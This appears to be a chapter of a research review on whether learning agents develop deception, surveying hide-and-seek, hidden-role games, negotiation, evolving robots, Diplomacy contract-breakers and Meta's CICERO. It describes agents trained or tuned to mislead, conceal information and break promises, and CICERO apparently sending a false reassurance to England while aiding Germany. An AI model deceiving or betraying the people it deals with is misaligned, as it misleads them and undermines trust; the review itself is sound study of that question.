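Supporters of the convergent-skill reading can still find considerable support in the experiment. Two teams with opposite goals learned to control the same objects, although neither was rewarded for touching them. The hiders did much of this before they could earn any reward. They also locked ramps away to deprive the seekers of a resource, the sort of behaviour Turner and colleagues conjectured would be common among optimal agents.

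The agents also used tools when the goal changed. When hiders could earn extra reward by eating food while hidden, they built forts around the food. In another version, seekers scored by collecting food instead of by seeing hiders, and the hiders lost the same amount. The hiders learned to use the preparation phase, when the seekers couldn't move, to push them into a corner and wall them in with boxes. If agents can learn to imprison opponents by trial and error without a hint, they might also learn to lie wherever a lie would remove an obstacle.

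The hiders' behaviour in these experiments depended closely on the details of each game. The designers expected hiders in the food-collecting game to build a large fort around the food, but the hiders never did. In a third version, food kept reappearing at new places within a central square. The hiders enclosed the whole square when its sides were a fifth as long as the arena's, but when the sides were a quarter as long, they ignored the food and built a small fort to protect themselves. All these games gave the hiders a head start and movable boxes.

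Hide-and-seek is good evidence that agents can learn useful intermediate steps that nobody rewards, such as blocking a doorway with a box. A box works whatever the other agents believe, but a lie works only if another agent responds to it. Testing whether agents also learn to deceive therefore requires a game in which they can affect what others believe. Leibo and colleagues mention a theory that human intelligence evolved through this kind of contest, as people needed to manipulate increasingly clever companions.

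### Hidden Agenda

*Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2022) introduces a game inspired by Among Us. Four Crewmates collect fuel for their ship while one Impostor tries to freeze them with a short-range beam. The Impostor knows everyone's role, but the Crewmates know only their own. The players meet to vote every 200 time steps, or sooner if a Crewmate sees the beam from outside its range. Each meeting lasts 25 steps, and players can see one another's votes and change their own but cannot talk. A player with at least half of the final votes goes to jail.

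Each member of the winning team received +4, and each member of the losing team received −4. To speed up learning, the designers also gave Crewmates 0.25 for picking up fuel and 0.25 for depositing it. The Impostor got 1 for freezing a Crewmate, who lost 1. No agent received a reward for deception itself, so deception could increase the Impostor's reward only by helping it freeze Crewmates and win.

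The researchers trained a standard agent and a modified one ten times each, for a billion time steps per run. The modified version added a training signal that pushed each agent's memory to encode who the Impostor was. Its critic, like the one in hide-and-seek, received information that the agent didn't.

In all ten runs with the standard agent, the Impostor ended up usually winning by freezing the Crewmates. The researchers also trained modified agents directly to identify the Impostor. With these agents, the Impostor still came to win by freezing in five runs, but the Crewmates came to win by voting in three and mainly by collecting fuel in two.

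In one fuel-collecting run, the Crewmates moved in two pairs, and partners tended to vote alike. This resembles a common human tactic in Among Us, where players pair up so that a partner can witness an attack. But all the Crewmates shared the team's result, so they were teammates rather than allies.

The closest Kopparapu and colleagues came to measuring deception was to track how badly the Crewmates' memories predicted the Impostor's identity. These errors fell early in the runs that the Crewmates went on to dominate, but by the end the errors were similar in all three patterns. The researchers presumed that the Impostor had improved. An Impostor could become harder to identify by misleading others or just by staying out of sight, and some Impostors did learn to freeze only isolated Crewmates.

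One game comes closer to deception. After the Impostor tried and failed to freeze a Crewmate, the group was unsure which of the two had fired and voted out the Crewmate. In the next meeting, the Impostor voted for a Crewmate who was voting against it, then switched to another who was mistakenly voting for a player already in jail. A vote for any Crewmate would have helped the Impostor, so these votes may not have been attempts at framing, although they look that way to a human viewer. The researchers describe their account of the game as an interpretation after the fact.

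### A reward for being misread

In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) measured deception more directly. Their game, Rescue the General, has four blue soldiers, one red soldier and one green lumberjack. The blue team must drag a general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two soldiers. Red must find and shoot him, while green wants only to harvest trees. Red can see the role of any player in view, but the others cannot. Players can communicate only by moving and shooting.

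Red received a reward of 10 for killing the general, −10 if blue rescued him and 5 if time ran out. Blue received 10 in total for a rescue, some of it for steps toward it, −10 if the general died and −5 if time ran out. Green received 1 for each tree. In four training runs, agents received only these rewards. In four others, red also received a bonus for actions that would mislead others about its role.

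The bonus uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. An observer who sees an action should multiply their belief that the player is red by

ρ = P(action | red) / P(action)

The ratio ρ is the probability that a red player would act this way, divided by the probability that a player of unknown role would, given what the observer already believes. Red's bonus is −log ρ, which is positive when the action makes the observer less inclined to believe the player is red. During training, each agent learned to estimate what the others would infer from its actions.

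Suppose a blue soldier thinks a stranger has a 20% chance of being red, and the stranger makes a move that red would make 10% of the time and anyone else 40% of the time. The overall chance of the move is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.34, so ρ is 0.1 / 0.34, or about 0.29, and blue's suspicion falls from 20% to about 6%. With natural logarithms, red's reward is about 1.2 before scaling. If the 10% and 40% were swapped, ρ would be 2.5, blue's suspicion would rise to 50%, and red would lose about 0.9.

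Aitchison and colleagues tested the effect by recording the probability that blue agents assigned to other players' true roles. By the end of training, this averaged 0.707 against ordinary red agents and 0.617 against those with the bonus. Guessing from the number of players on each team would have scored 0.659, so they concluded that the deceptive agents left the blue agents worse off than if they had observed nothing. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the 95% confidence intervals, roughly 0.64 to 0.78 and 0.54 to 0.70, overlap and both include 0.659.

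Red's average game score rose from −8.71 to −7.21 with the bonus. That gain is statistically clearer, though red still lost most of its games.

The researchers also calculated the bonus for agents that never received it, which let them check for deception that had not been rewarded. Red did not learn to deceive without the bonus, although deceiving seems to have helped it win. Blue acted honestly because its members had to recognise one another to work together. Green began honestly but became increasingly deceptive, which surprised the researchers. They suspected that red was pretending to be green, and that green therefore had to avoid looking green to escape blue's attacks. If so, green's deception was useful even without the bonus, as the convergent-skill reading would predict. But it was also a response to other agents' behaviour in this game, and in half of the runs the researchers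 had been rewarding red for disguising itself.

Red's failure is harder to interpret. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception was either less valuable than they had expected or too hard to learn. The higher scores with the bonus make the second explanation more plausible, because the bonus gave red feedback on each action, while ordinary rewards came only at the end of the game.

Red may also have needed more training. Each run lasted 50 million game steps, while OpenAI's hiders played about 6 billion before they began building forts. The games are too different for a close comparison, however. *Hidden-Role Games* (2023) notes that deep-learning studies of this kind came with no theoretical guarantees, so an agent that never deceives may have found a good honest strategy or may have stopped improving too early.

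These studies also usually left out communication, which removed the most obvious way to deceive. Aitchison and colleagues cite an older experiment in which teams of robots competed for food and could signal to one another. Over generations of simulated evolution, some teams developed misleading signals that harmed their opponents and reduced competition for the food.

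## Experiments that change what agents are rewarded for

Aitchison and colleagues rewarded an agent directly for deception. Other researchers have left deception and alliances out of the reward and changed other incentives, such as how much an agent gains when its partner does well, or what happens to an agent that breaks an agreement. Since the rest of the game stays the same, they can trace any new behaviour to the change they made.

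### Random preferences

*Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) starts with the prisoner's dilemma, a game that reinforcement learning handles badly. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the paper's version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator loses 2. In a single round, defecting is better whatever the other player does.

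Repeating the game can give a selfish player a reason to cooperate. Baker's game had a 10% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted ten rounds on average. If a player defects against a partner who will respond by defecting for the rest of the game, the player gains 2 immediately but loses an expected 18 later, by the same reasoning as in the condition for a lie to benefit the liar. A selfish player should therefore cooperate with such a partner. But when selfish agents learned by playing one another, they settled on constant defection. An agent can discover the benefit of cooperating only if its partner responds to its actions, which a partner that always defects does not do.

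Baker's remedy, randomised uncertain social preferences, gives agents a reason to watch each other. At the start of each training episode, a program divides the agents into random groups. It then gives every agent a set of random weights that say how much it cares about its own reward and about the rewards of others in its group. The weights form a matrix T with one row per agent, and each row adds up to 1. If r is the list of raw rewards from the game, agent i receives

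T(i,1) × r(1) + T(i,2) × r(2) + T(i,3) × r(3) + …

In an example with three agents, the third is in a group by itself and sits out. The first defects against the second, which cooperates. The raw rewards are (4, −2, 0).

| Agent | Weights | Calculation | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−2) | 2.2 |
| Second | 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × (−2) | 0.4 |
| Third | 0, 0, 1 | 1 × 0 | 0 |

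The weights determine what each agent should do in a single round. Suppose an agent puts weight w on its own reward and 1 − w on its partner's. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 4w − 2(1 − w) = 6w − 2. Defecting is better only if w is above 2/3, and the same threshold applies if the partner defects. So the first agent in the table, with a weight of 0.7, would defect, while the second, with 0.6, would cooperate.

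If agents knew all the weights, they could work this out without watching anyone's behaviour. Baker therefore added random errors to the matrix each agent saw. The typical size of the errors varied across agents and entries, and each agent knew how noisy its own readings were. One agent might know that its partner was generous while the partner had almost no idea what to expect in return. He reasoned that an agent uncertain about its partner's preferences would have to judge them from its partner's moves.

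After training, he tested the agents in the original game, where every agent cared only about its own reward and knew that the others did too, which could also happen in training. The agents still cooperated. They defected more often against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated, so they weren't naive. Agents that had faced more uncertainty in training learned to make this distinction sooner.

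Reciprocity never emerged when group members shared rewards equally and had no uncertainty. This fits Baker's reasoning. An agent in that version knows whether it is alone or on a team, so it can defect when alone and cooperate when on a team without looking at what its partner does.

The kind of uncertainty mattered too. When all the agents got the same noisy readings, they went back to always defecting. When they had equally noisy but separate readings, they learned to cooperate, but often kept cooperating with a partner that had defected every time. Replacing an agent with an earlier version of itself 10% of the time during training also helped. This exposed the agents to more varied partners.

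Baker then tested whether agents responded to each other's reputations. Three agents took turns playing in pairs, with the third watching. In one test, an agent watched until the last round, when it met a partner it had never played. It was usually more willing to defect if the partner had been defecting against others. Selfish agents never learned this, and neither did agents trained with random preferences but no uncertainty. A harder test required an agent to remember a good partner over several rounds and tell it apart from a persistent defector. In some runs the agents cooperated up to 60% more with the good partner, but they were far from perfect.

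At test time, the selfishly trained agents and Baker's agents had the same goal and played the same game, but the selfishly trained agents defected while Baker's cooperated. The difference must therefore come from their training. This complicates both readings of deception in games, since an agent's behaviour may depend as much on the partners it met during training as on what serves its current goal.

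### Finding and keeping a partner

Baker's second game, Prisoner's Buddy, has five players, so potential allies can compete with each other, which isn't possible in a two-player game. In each round, a player chooses one other player or nobody. Two players who choose each other each get 2 points. A player whose choice isn't returned loses 2, and the player it chose gets 1. Choosing nobody is worth 0. Each game had about ten scoring rounds, and before each one the agents had four practice steps in which they could indicate a choice without affecting their scores.

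With five players, at least one is always without a partner, so allies face outside offers. Suppose Alice and Bob have been choosing each other and Eve is alone. If Alice and Eve switch to each other while Bob still chooses Alice, Alice gets 2 from her new alliance and 1 from Bob's wasted choice, for a total of 3, up from 2. Eve goes from 0 to 2, and Bob loses 2.

Baker describes this as a temptation to betray a teammate, but the temptation is mild. If rewards from different players add up, Alice would also get 3 by staying with Bob when Eve chooses her, so she would gain nothing in that round by leaving him. The game is a better test of whether agents can pair off and stay together than of whether they can resist a profitable betrayal.

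The selfish agents formed no teams and earned 0 on average. Agents trained with random preferences divided into pairs that often lasted for nearly the whole game. This pairing was more reliable when training included more uncertainty, and when it divided the agents into separate groups instead of letting every agent care a little about every other.

By the definition used here, the behaviour is a real alliance at test time, because the partners no longer shared a reward and either could leave. But training had repeatedly put agents in groups that did share rewards, and the researchers had chosen those groups partly because pairs would be useful later. The agents may have learned that cooperation benefits them, or they may just have formed a habit of staying with whoever stays with them.

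The third game, Oasis, took place in a simulated physical world like the one for hide-and-seek. Each of three agents earned a reward of 1 for every step it survived and lost 100 when it died. Agents started with 20 health and lost 1 per step. A single food pellet provided between 2.1 and 2.7 health per step, divided among the agents eating at the same time, so it could keep two agents alive but not three. An attack took 5 health from its target. A dead agent waited 100 steps at the edge of the arena and then returned at full health.

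Two agents could do well by keeping the third away from the food. But if one of them got hurt in the fight, its partner might have an incentive to abandon it for the third agent, which would come back healthy.

Deaths among the selfish agents were spread fairly evenly, which suggests that no two of them had joined forces for long. Among agents with random preferences and high uncertainty, one agent suffered as many as 90% of the deaths in a game. Baker took this as a sign that the other two had formed a coalition. The measure is indirect, since two agents might tolerate each other without defending each other. The apparent coalitions also did worse than a fixed team of two that he trained for comparison, so the agents had not learned to work together as well as they could have.

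These results resemble the scenario that Turner called implausibly specific, in which agents train together on many tasks and come to value coalitions. Baker's agents trained under many preferences and formed lasting partnerships that nobody had directly rewarded. The resemblance is limited because all the preferences were mixtures of the players' own scores, and none favoured harming another player. In a later note, Baker wrote that he had also tried preferences for harming others and that reputations then emerged much more reliably.

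### Selfish and generous negotiators

Baker's agents could not send messages, so they could not lie in words. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) let agents exchange cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages, and varied how much the other agent's gains counted toward each agent's reward. Two agents had to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent had a private value for each type of item, from 0 to 10 per unit. They took turns making proposals until one accepted, and if they ran out of turns, both got nothing. The number of turns varied at random between 4 and 10, because with a fixed limit the agent making the last offer could demand almost everything.

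Selfish agents were rewarded for the value of their own share, and prosocial agents for the combined value of both shares, so two prosocial agents had identical goals. The agents could communicate by showing each other their proposals, which were binding if accepted, or by exchanging strings of symbols that had no meaning at the start of training. The researchers tested the agents with each method alone, with both, and with neither.

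Selfish agents bargained well when they could see each other's proposals. In one game, the pool held five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. Agent A valued each pepper at 8, each cherry at 7 and the strawberry at 1, while agent B valued them at 8, 3 and 2. A opened by asking for four strawberries, more than the pool held, but both agents then reduced their demands. B's last offer was worth 37 to A and 35 to B, a total of 72 out of a possible 77.

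The same agents made no use of free messages. With messages alone, selfish pairs earned 75% of the best joint reward, compared with 77% when they couldn't communicate at all. Most of their messages repeated a single symbol, and each agent tried to take everything. Prosocial pairs earned 99% with messages, up from 95% without communication. In these pairs, one agent learned to describe its values while the other worked out the best division.

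To test what the messages revealed, Cao and colleagues trained a separate program to guess the agents' private values from them. For the agent that moved second, the program was right 81% of the time with prosocial pairs and 25% with selfish pairs, compared with 20% when given no messages.

The selfish agents therefore produced uninformative messages rather than lies, as the theory of cheap talk predicts when interests diverge too far. The result also fits the problem of learning to lie from scratch, since a selfish agent couldn't mislead its partner about peppers when the partner had never learned a word for them. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey of agents that develop their own signals, reports a similar failure in other games with self-interested agents.

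Making both agents prosocial also removed the conflict of interest, and with it any reason to deceive, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the objective. Cao and colleagues also suspected that selfish agents did badly partly because they had no memory of earlier games. If they met repeatedly, they could punish a partner whose words and proposals didn't match.

In another experiment, name tags helped a selfish agent identify generous partners and take more from them. One agent trained against a community of ten, of which one or five were prosocial. Without name tags, a selfish agent that moved first and could see proposals got 81% of the most it could have earned from the lone prosocial member. With name tags, it got 96%. With five prosocial members, name tags raised the figure from 82% to 100%. Although Baker's agents used knowledge of their partners to reward good behaviour,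 this result shows that making agents recognisable doesn't by itself lead to honesty.

### Robots that hid the food

Messages can also begin as by-products. *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) simulated robots that inadvertently revealed the location of food. Ten robots moved around a square arena with a food source and a poison source. Both sources gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only when it was close. It gained 1 point for each unit of time near the food and lost 1 for each near the poison. It could also emit blue light, which the other robots could see, and doing so carried no penalty.

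The researchers used simulated evolution instead of reinforcement learning. Each robot had 33 genes, numbers that determined how it responded to what it saw. After each generation, the researchers kept the best 20% of 1,000 robots and mixed and mutated their genes to make the next generation. They did not reward robots for showing or hiding anything. They ran the simulation for 500 generations and repeated the whole experiment 20 times.

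In one version, all robots emitted blue light at random. As they got better at finding food, they gathered around it, so the area near the food became brighter. Other robots evolved to approach the light. This was bad for the robots already feeding, because only eight could fit around the food and latecomers sometimes pushed them away.

In the other version, the robots' genes could also control when they emitted light. The light was most informative about the food's direction in generation 16. After that, the robots evolved to emit less light, especially near the food. By the last ten generations, 61.5% of them never lit up near the food, and 11.2% lit up there more than half the time.

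Mitri and colleagues found that the secrecy never became complete because selection for it weakened. As the light became less informative, other robots paid less attention to it, so a robot that lit up near the food attracted fewer competitors and lost less by doing so. The result was a stable mixture in which some robots concealed the food's location and others didn't, and some followed the light while others avoided it.

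National Geographic's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* calls this deception, but most of it is concealment under the definition used here. A dark robot didn't make another believe the food was somewhere else. Because so many robots gathered at the food, the light still pointed slightly towards it on average, and following the light remained mildly useful. A robot that lit up near the poison to draw others away would have been a better example of deception, but the study doesn't show that robots evolved to do this for that reason.

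It is still good evidence that agents will hide information when hiding it is useful. The robots had never seen a human game, had no assigned role and received points only for food and poison. However, the two versions differed in whether the robots could control their light, and the conflict over food was the same in both. Mitri (2015) covers experiments that varied the conflict itself. The reliability of the robots' signals depended on how closely related the robots in a group were and whether selection favoured the best individuals or the best groups. Close relatives share genes, so a robot that helps them find food also helps to pass on its own genes. Groups of relatives evolved reliable signals, while unrelated robots that competed as individuals evolved unreliable ones, some of them deceptive.

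### Broken contracts in Diplomacy

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind changed the penalty for dishonesty but kept the goal of winning. They began with agents that played Diplomacy without talking. These agents had first learned to imitate human players and then improved through reinforcement learning. The researchers then let the agents negotiate, but only by agreeing on contracts for the next turn, using one of two protocols. Unlike CICERO, the agents never used ordinary language.

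Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, any two players could agree to a peace contract. It barred each from moving into a province the other occupied, entering or holding the other's supply centres, or helping anyone else do so. The contract took effect only if both players proposed it. Under the Propose-Choose protocol, a player could offer each of the others a contract that specified every move the two would make. Each player then picked one of the contracts it had offered or received, and a contract took effect only if both parties picked it.

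An agent decided which contracts to agree to by simulating how the next turn might go with and without a contract and estimating each player's chance of winning. For the more detailed contracts, it looked for the deal with the highest product of the two players' gains. A contract that raised both players' chances by 3 percentage points would score 3 × 3 = 9, so the agents would prefer it to one that gave one player 7 points and the other 1, which would score 7.

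When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't, and up to 1.56 times as often with peace contracts. The researchers then made the contracts unenforceable, as agreements are in the real game, and introduced several kinds of agents.

| Agent | What it does after agreeing to a contract | Where the behaviour came from |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiator | Keeps it | Researchers' rule |
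| Simple Deviator | Picks its moves as if there were no contract | Researchers' rule |
| Conditional Deviator | Breaks it whenever a simulation shows any gain | Researchers' rule |
| Binary Negotiator | Keeps it, but stops dealing with anyone who breaks one | Researchers' rule |
| Sanctioning Agent | Keeps it, but tries to hurt the chances of anyone who breaks one | Researchers' rule |
| Learned Deviator | Keeps it until a good moment comes, then acts as a Conditional Deviator | Researchers' rule, with a search to find the best moment |

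Breaking contracts was very effective against partners that didn't respond to it. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as Baseline Negotiators. Even Simple Deviators had a clear advantage, although they acted as if they had never made an agreement and didn't plan around their partners' trust. They benefited only because their partners had limited their own moves.

These results show that betrayal is useful in Diplomacy, but not that agents discover it, because the researchers programmed both kinds of deviator to break contracts. They also programmed other agents to punish deviators. A Binary Negotiator refused all further deals with a deviator, which greatly reduced the deviator's advantage and sometimes reversed it. A Sanctioning Agent went further and chose moves that maximised the difference between its own chance of winning and the deviator's.

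Suppose one move gives the Sanctioning Agent a 20% chance of winning and the deviator 25%, while another gives them 17% and 15%. The first scores −5 (20 − 25) and the second scores 2 (17 − 15), so the agent takes the second, giving up 3 percentage points of its own chance to lower the deviator's by 10. When most players were Sanctioning Agents, Conditional Deviators won much less often than Sanctioning Agents did.

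Conditional Deviators broke contracts for even a tiny gain, which usually turned their partners against them early in the game. Kramár and colleagues therefore built the Learned Deviator, which broke a contract only when the immediate gain was above one threshold and its partners' ability to retaliate was below another. They searched for these thresholds by testing each pair in more than 40,000 games against six Sanctioning Agents.

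The best Learned Deviators kept 99.8% of their contracts under the Mutual Proposal protocol and 99.7% under the other protocol. They won 1.7% and 1.0% more often than a Sanctioning Agent, respectively. Even the 1.7% advantage is tiny in practice. If every game had a single winner, the deviator would win about 145 games in 1,000 and each of the other players about 143.

When these agents broke a contract, they tended to do so late, on turn 82 on average in games that lasted 101 turns, or turn 93 of 110 under the second protocol. They won slightly more than half of those games. Kramár and colleagues found it striking that people also sometimes keep their promises until a crucial betrayal near the end, and they suggest that the structure of Diplomacy makes this an effective way to win for both. But they had also built the agent to wait until the immediate gain was large and retaliation would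 be weak. The thresholds for both were set by the search, and moments that met them were rare.

The punishment was not entirely stable. Sanctions also hurt the agent that imposes them, especially when many players break contracts, so an agent that kept learning might stop punishing or start to break contracts itself. Kramár and colleagues found that a community of Sanctioning Agents was close to an equilibrium but not in one. They suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, reputations or something like a court could help, but they tested none of these.

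### Changing goals and changing penalties

Of these changes, the threat of punishment is the most informative about deception because the deviator's goal stayed the same. The Conditional Deviator and the Learned Deviator both try to win, but the Conditional Deviator breaks contracts all the time, while the Learned Deviator almost never does because it was tuned to opponents that retaliate. Keeping a promise can therefore be a means to an end just as breaking it can, which fits Bostrom's point that an agent nobody trusts misses out on good deals. Anyone who counts deception as a convergent means should also count honesty as one, and say which conditions favour each.

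This counts against the strongest convergent-skill reading, in which capable agents tend towards deception almost everywhere. It fits a weaker reading better, because betrayal benefited agents under two quite different kinds of contract, and frequent betrayal stopped benefiting them only when a determined majority punished it. If real institutions punish less consistently than six Sanctioning Agents do, many situations could still reward the occasional broken promise.

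Shared goals removed the motive to deceive more thoroughly but made the test less relevant, because few negotiators outside a laboratory value their counterpart's profits as much as their own. Baker's results are more encouraging, because his agents kept cooperating after he removed their concern for others. To do so, they needed a history of partners whose intentions they couldn't be sure of and who varied enough to be worth telling apart.

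The experiments provide much less evidence that agents learn to lie than that they learn to conceal information. Cao's selfish negotiators never learned to say anything useful, and most of the robots near the food stopped emitting light. The main exception is the unrelated robots that sent deceptive signals. Concealment is probably easier to learn because it needs no shared language. Agents that start with a human language could behave very differently, since their listeners understand them from the first message.

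None of the researchers varied goals as widely as a test of instrumental convergence requires. They changed how much weight an agent gave to another agent's score, or what other agents would do to it, but the agents' goal was always points, food or victory. A proper test would give agents unrelated aims, like those of the buyers for the museum and the railway, and put them in the same bargaining position.

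Small games also make dishonesty unusually easy to define and detect. A contract in the Diplomacy experiments listed exactly which moves were allowed, and every player could see on the next turn whether someone had broken it. The Sanctioning Agents never had to decide whether a partner had lied, changed its mind or meant something else. People who negotiate in ordinary language often promise support without saying which army will provide it or for how long, so an ally who feels betrayed may not be able to prove that a promise was broken.

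## CICERO's promises and betrayals in games with people

CICERO negotiates in ordinary English, so its promises can be as vague or short-lived as a person's. Its developers tried to make it honest, so any lies it told are more informative than those of an agent nobody tried to restrain. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe its two main parts, a planner that chooses moves and a language model that writes messages. Whether CICERO lied, and in what sense, depends a good deal on how these parts work together.

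### How CICERO decides what to say

Meta (2022) presented CICERO as an agent that tells other players its plans and proposes moves that fit in with them. During each negotiation period, it repeats these steps:

1. It predicts each other player's move from the board, recent moves and its conversation with that player.
2. It chooses the move that should earn it the highest score if those predictions are right.
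3. It picks the move it would most like the recipient to make, out of those the recipient might plausibly make. The language model then writes a message that fits both moves.
4. Filters discard the message if it looks like nonsense, contradicts the plan or gives too much away.
5. After each message it sends or receives, it plans again. When time runs out, it plays the last move it chose.

Bakhtin and colleagues call the pair of moves in the third step an intent. After general training on internet text, the 2.7-billion-parameter language model learned to predict nearly 13 million messages from online games, whose players sometimes lied. To learn how intents relate to words, it needed each message labeled with the moves the message was about. The moves that the sender went on to play would have made poor labels. If France offered to support Germany into Belgium and then attacked Germany instead,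 the model would have learned to offer support when it was planning an attack.

The researchers instead labelled each message with the moves that would probably have followed if the sender had meant it and both players had agreed. In *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) report that they trained the model that supplied these labels without the 5% of turns in which a player seemed most likely to have lied. They judged this by how well a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" would have fitted the start of the next turn. The language model still learned from the liars' messages, but the labels matched what the lies described, so a model given a real plan would tend to describe that plan.

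This mostly worked. Two expert players, both co-authors, judged unfiltered messages for 126 situations. They found 93% of the messages consistent with the plan, compared with 83% for a version trained without intents.

However, CICERO planned only its current turn in this way. For later turns, the intent contained moves that were likely under a model of human players. When CICERO promised support for next year, it had no carefully chosen plan for that year.

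### How closely it follows people

The planner also had to allow for human habits. The team had earlier trained an agent through self-play for Diplomacy without talk. It was superhuman in two-player versions but did poorly in games with several people, because it had never learned what human allies expect. CICERO's planning method, piKL, therefore assumes that each player wants a high score but also tends to play as people usually do. It predicts that a player will choose move a with a probability given by

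P(a) ∝ h(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1. The term h(a) is the probability of the move according to a model that imitates people and is given the conversation. Q(a) is the player's expected score from the move. The number λ sets how much weight imitation gets relative to expected score. The rule follows from assuming that a player maximises expected score minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another.

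Suppose a player has promised peace and can either keep the promise or attack. The imitation model assigns a probability of 0.8 to keeping the promise and 0.2 to attacking. The expected score is 0.5 for keeping the promise and 0.8 for attacking, a much larger gap than is usual in a real turn.

| | Keep the promise | Attack | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.1 | 0.8 × exp(5) ≈ 119 | 0.2 × exp(8) ≈ 596 | 83% |
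| λ = 1 | 0.8 × exp(0.5) ≈ 1.32 | 0.2 × exp(0.8) ≈ 0.45 | 25% |

The higher a player's λ, the more the player follows typical human play instead of maximizing points. Each player's λ was unknown, so CICERO used six values, from 0.001 to 0.3, and adjusted them for how uncertain the position was. It also had to repeat the calculation many times, because each player's best move depends on what the others are likely to do.

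This rule predicts what players will do. CICERO chose its own move differently, by taking the one with the highest value of

Q(a) + 0.003 × log h(a)

In the example, keeping the promise scores 0.499 and attacking scores 0.795, so CICERO would attack every time. Because people would keep the promise four times out of five, keeping it gains an advantage over attacking, but only of about 0.004. If 999 people in 1,000 would keep it, that advantage would be about 0.02. For comparison, an average player scores 0.143 in a whole game. Bakhtin and colleagues deliberately kept this effect small so that CICERO could depart from the usual human move when it was a poor one.

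CICERO therefore wrote messages that matched its current plan, but its earlier promises influenced its moves only when two moves were worth nearly the same.

The expected scores were also incomplete, because they came from a model that learned through self-play without messages and saw only the board and recent moves. In the condition for a profitable lie, a liar risks losing an alliance worth c per round. CICERO could account for that loss only to the extent that it showed on the board. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that CICERO didn't consider how its messages would affect its relationships over the course of a game, so it probably underestimated how much it would lose by breaking a promise.

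### What the filters removed

Sixteen classifiers looked for nonsense, such as references to moves that nobody had made. Another filter estimated whether each message made CICERO's planned move look less likely. The researchers tuned it on 1,013 messages from games with an early version, 20 of which contradicted the plan. It caught 13 of these (65%) and would have let the other seven through.

Another filter targeted messages that revealed too much of CICERO's plan. The language model was given the real plan when it wrote messages, so it could warn a victim of a coming attack. To prevent this, the system generated eight candidate messages, estimated how the recipient would respond to each, and scored CICERO's planned move against that response. If the best and worst scores differed enough, it discarded the bottom three candidates and sent one of the other five at random. The researchers set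 the threshold so that this happened about 15% of the time. Brown and colleagues compare the problem to rock-paper-scissors, where a player who intends to play rock should not announce it.

This filter encouraged equivocation because it would often pass a bland message but block a frank one. It could also have slightly favoured lies. If one of the eight candidate messages falsely reassured the victim, it would probably have scored well, and its chance of being sent would have risen from one in eight to one in five. Only the imperfect check against the plan could then have stopped it. The filter scored messages by their effect on the listener, whether or not they were true, though the developers did not intend to select lies.

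### Forty games in an online league

Meta entered CICERO in a league on the site webDiplomacy between August and October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and games stopped after eight game years. Each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of the number of supply centres they held. Seven equally good players would each average 14.3% of the score.

CICERO played 40 games with an average score of 25.8%, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. Among all 83 players it came tenth, but six of the nine above it had played only once. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

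The opponents could not see one another's usernames, and the researchers didn't tell them that a particular game included an AI agent. No messages during play suggested that anyone had noticed the agent, although one player expressed suspicion about one of CICERO's accounts in a post-game chat. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the short turns helped hide CICERO's mistakes, since people in a hurry make similar ones.

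### The charge of premeditated deception

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they achieved these results with an agent that was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, one of the developers, went further, saying it would "never intentionally backstab". Park and colleagues read transcripts from the experiment and disputed both statements in a paper that appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in a journal in 2024.

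They hold that a commitment is honest only if the speaker means it when making it and later keeps it. CICERO's developers had worked mainly on the first condition. A message could have misled someone because it contradicted CICERO's plan when CICERO sent it, because CICERO later changed its plan, or because the language model wrote what a person might have written in that position. The most likely explanation differs between transcripts.

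The most serious charge comes from a game in which CICERO, playing France, arranged with Germany to invade the North Sea and then promised to defend England there. Park and colleagues argue that CICERO cannot simply have changed its mind, because it made the promise after planning the invasion.

That order of events rules out the most innocent explanation, that a sincere ally later saw a better opportunity, but CICERO's plan could still have changed more than once. It planned again after every message, so it could have favoured Germany, then England, then Germany again within a few minutes. Its hardware setup makes this more plausible, because Meta ran each conversation on its own machine to keep up with the short turns. A new message from Germany did not interrupt the machine writing to England, and Brown and colleagues say that messages could therefore be slightly out of date with respect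 to other conversations.

The promise may equally have been false when CICERO sent it. The filter that compared messages with the plan missed about a third of contradictions in testing. It would have had particular trouble with this promise, which was to defend England *if* anyone invaded. An intent is a list of orders and can't express an "if", so the filter may have had no order to compare with the promise.

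Imitation could also have played a part. The language model had learned from the messages of human Diplomacy players, who often reassure a neighbour before attacking. Bakhtin and colleagues noticed that hostile plans were sometimes unfamiliar to the language model, since people rarely tell a victim what they intend. Given such a plan, the model might fall back on the friendly messages it knew.

We can't tell from the messages alone which of these happened, because it depends on what CICERO was planning when it wrote to England. If its plan was merely out of date, the false promise was an accident that helped it. If it was already planning to help Germany, the promise was deceptive by most people's standards.

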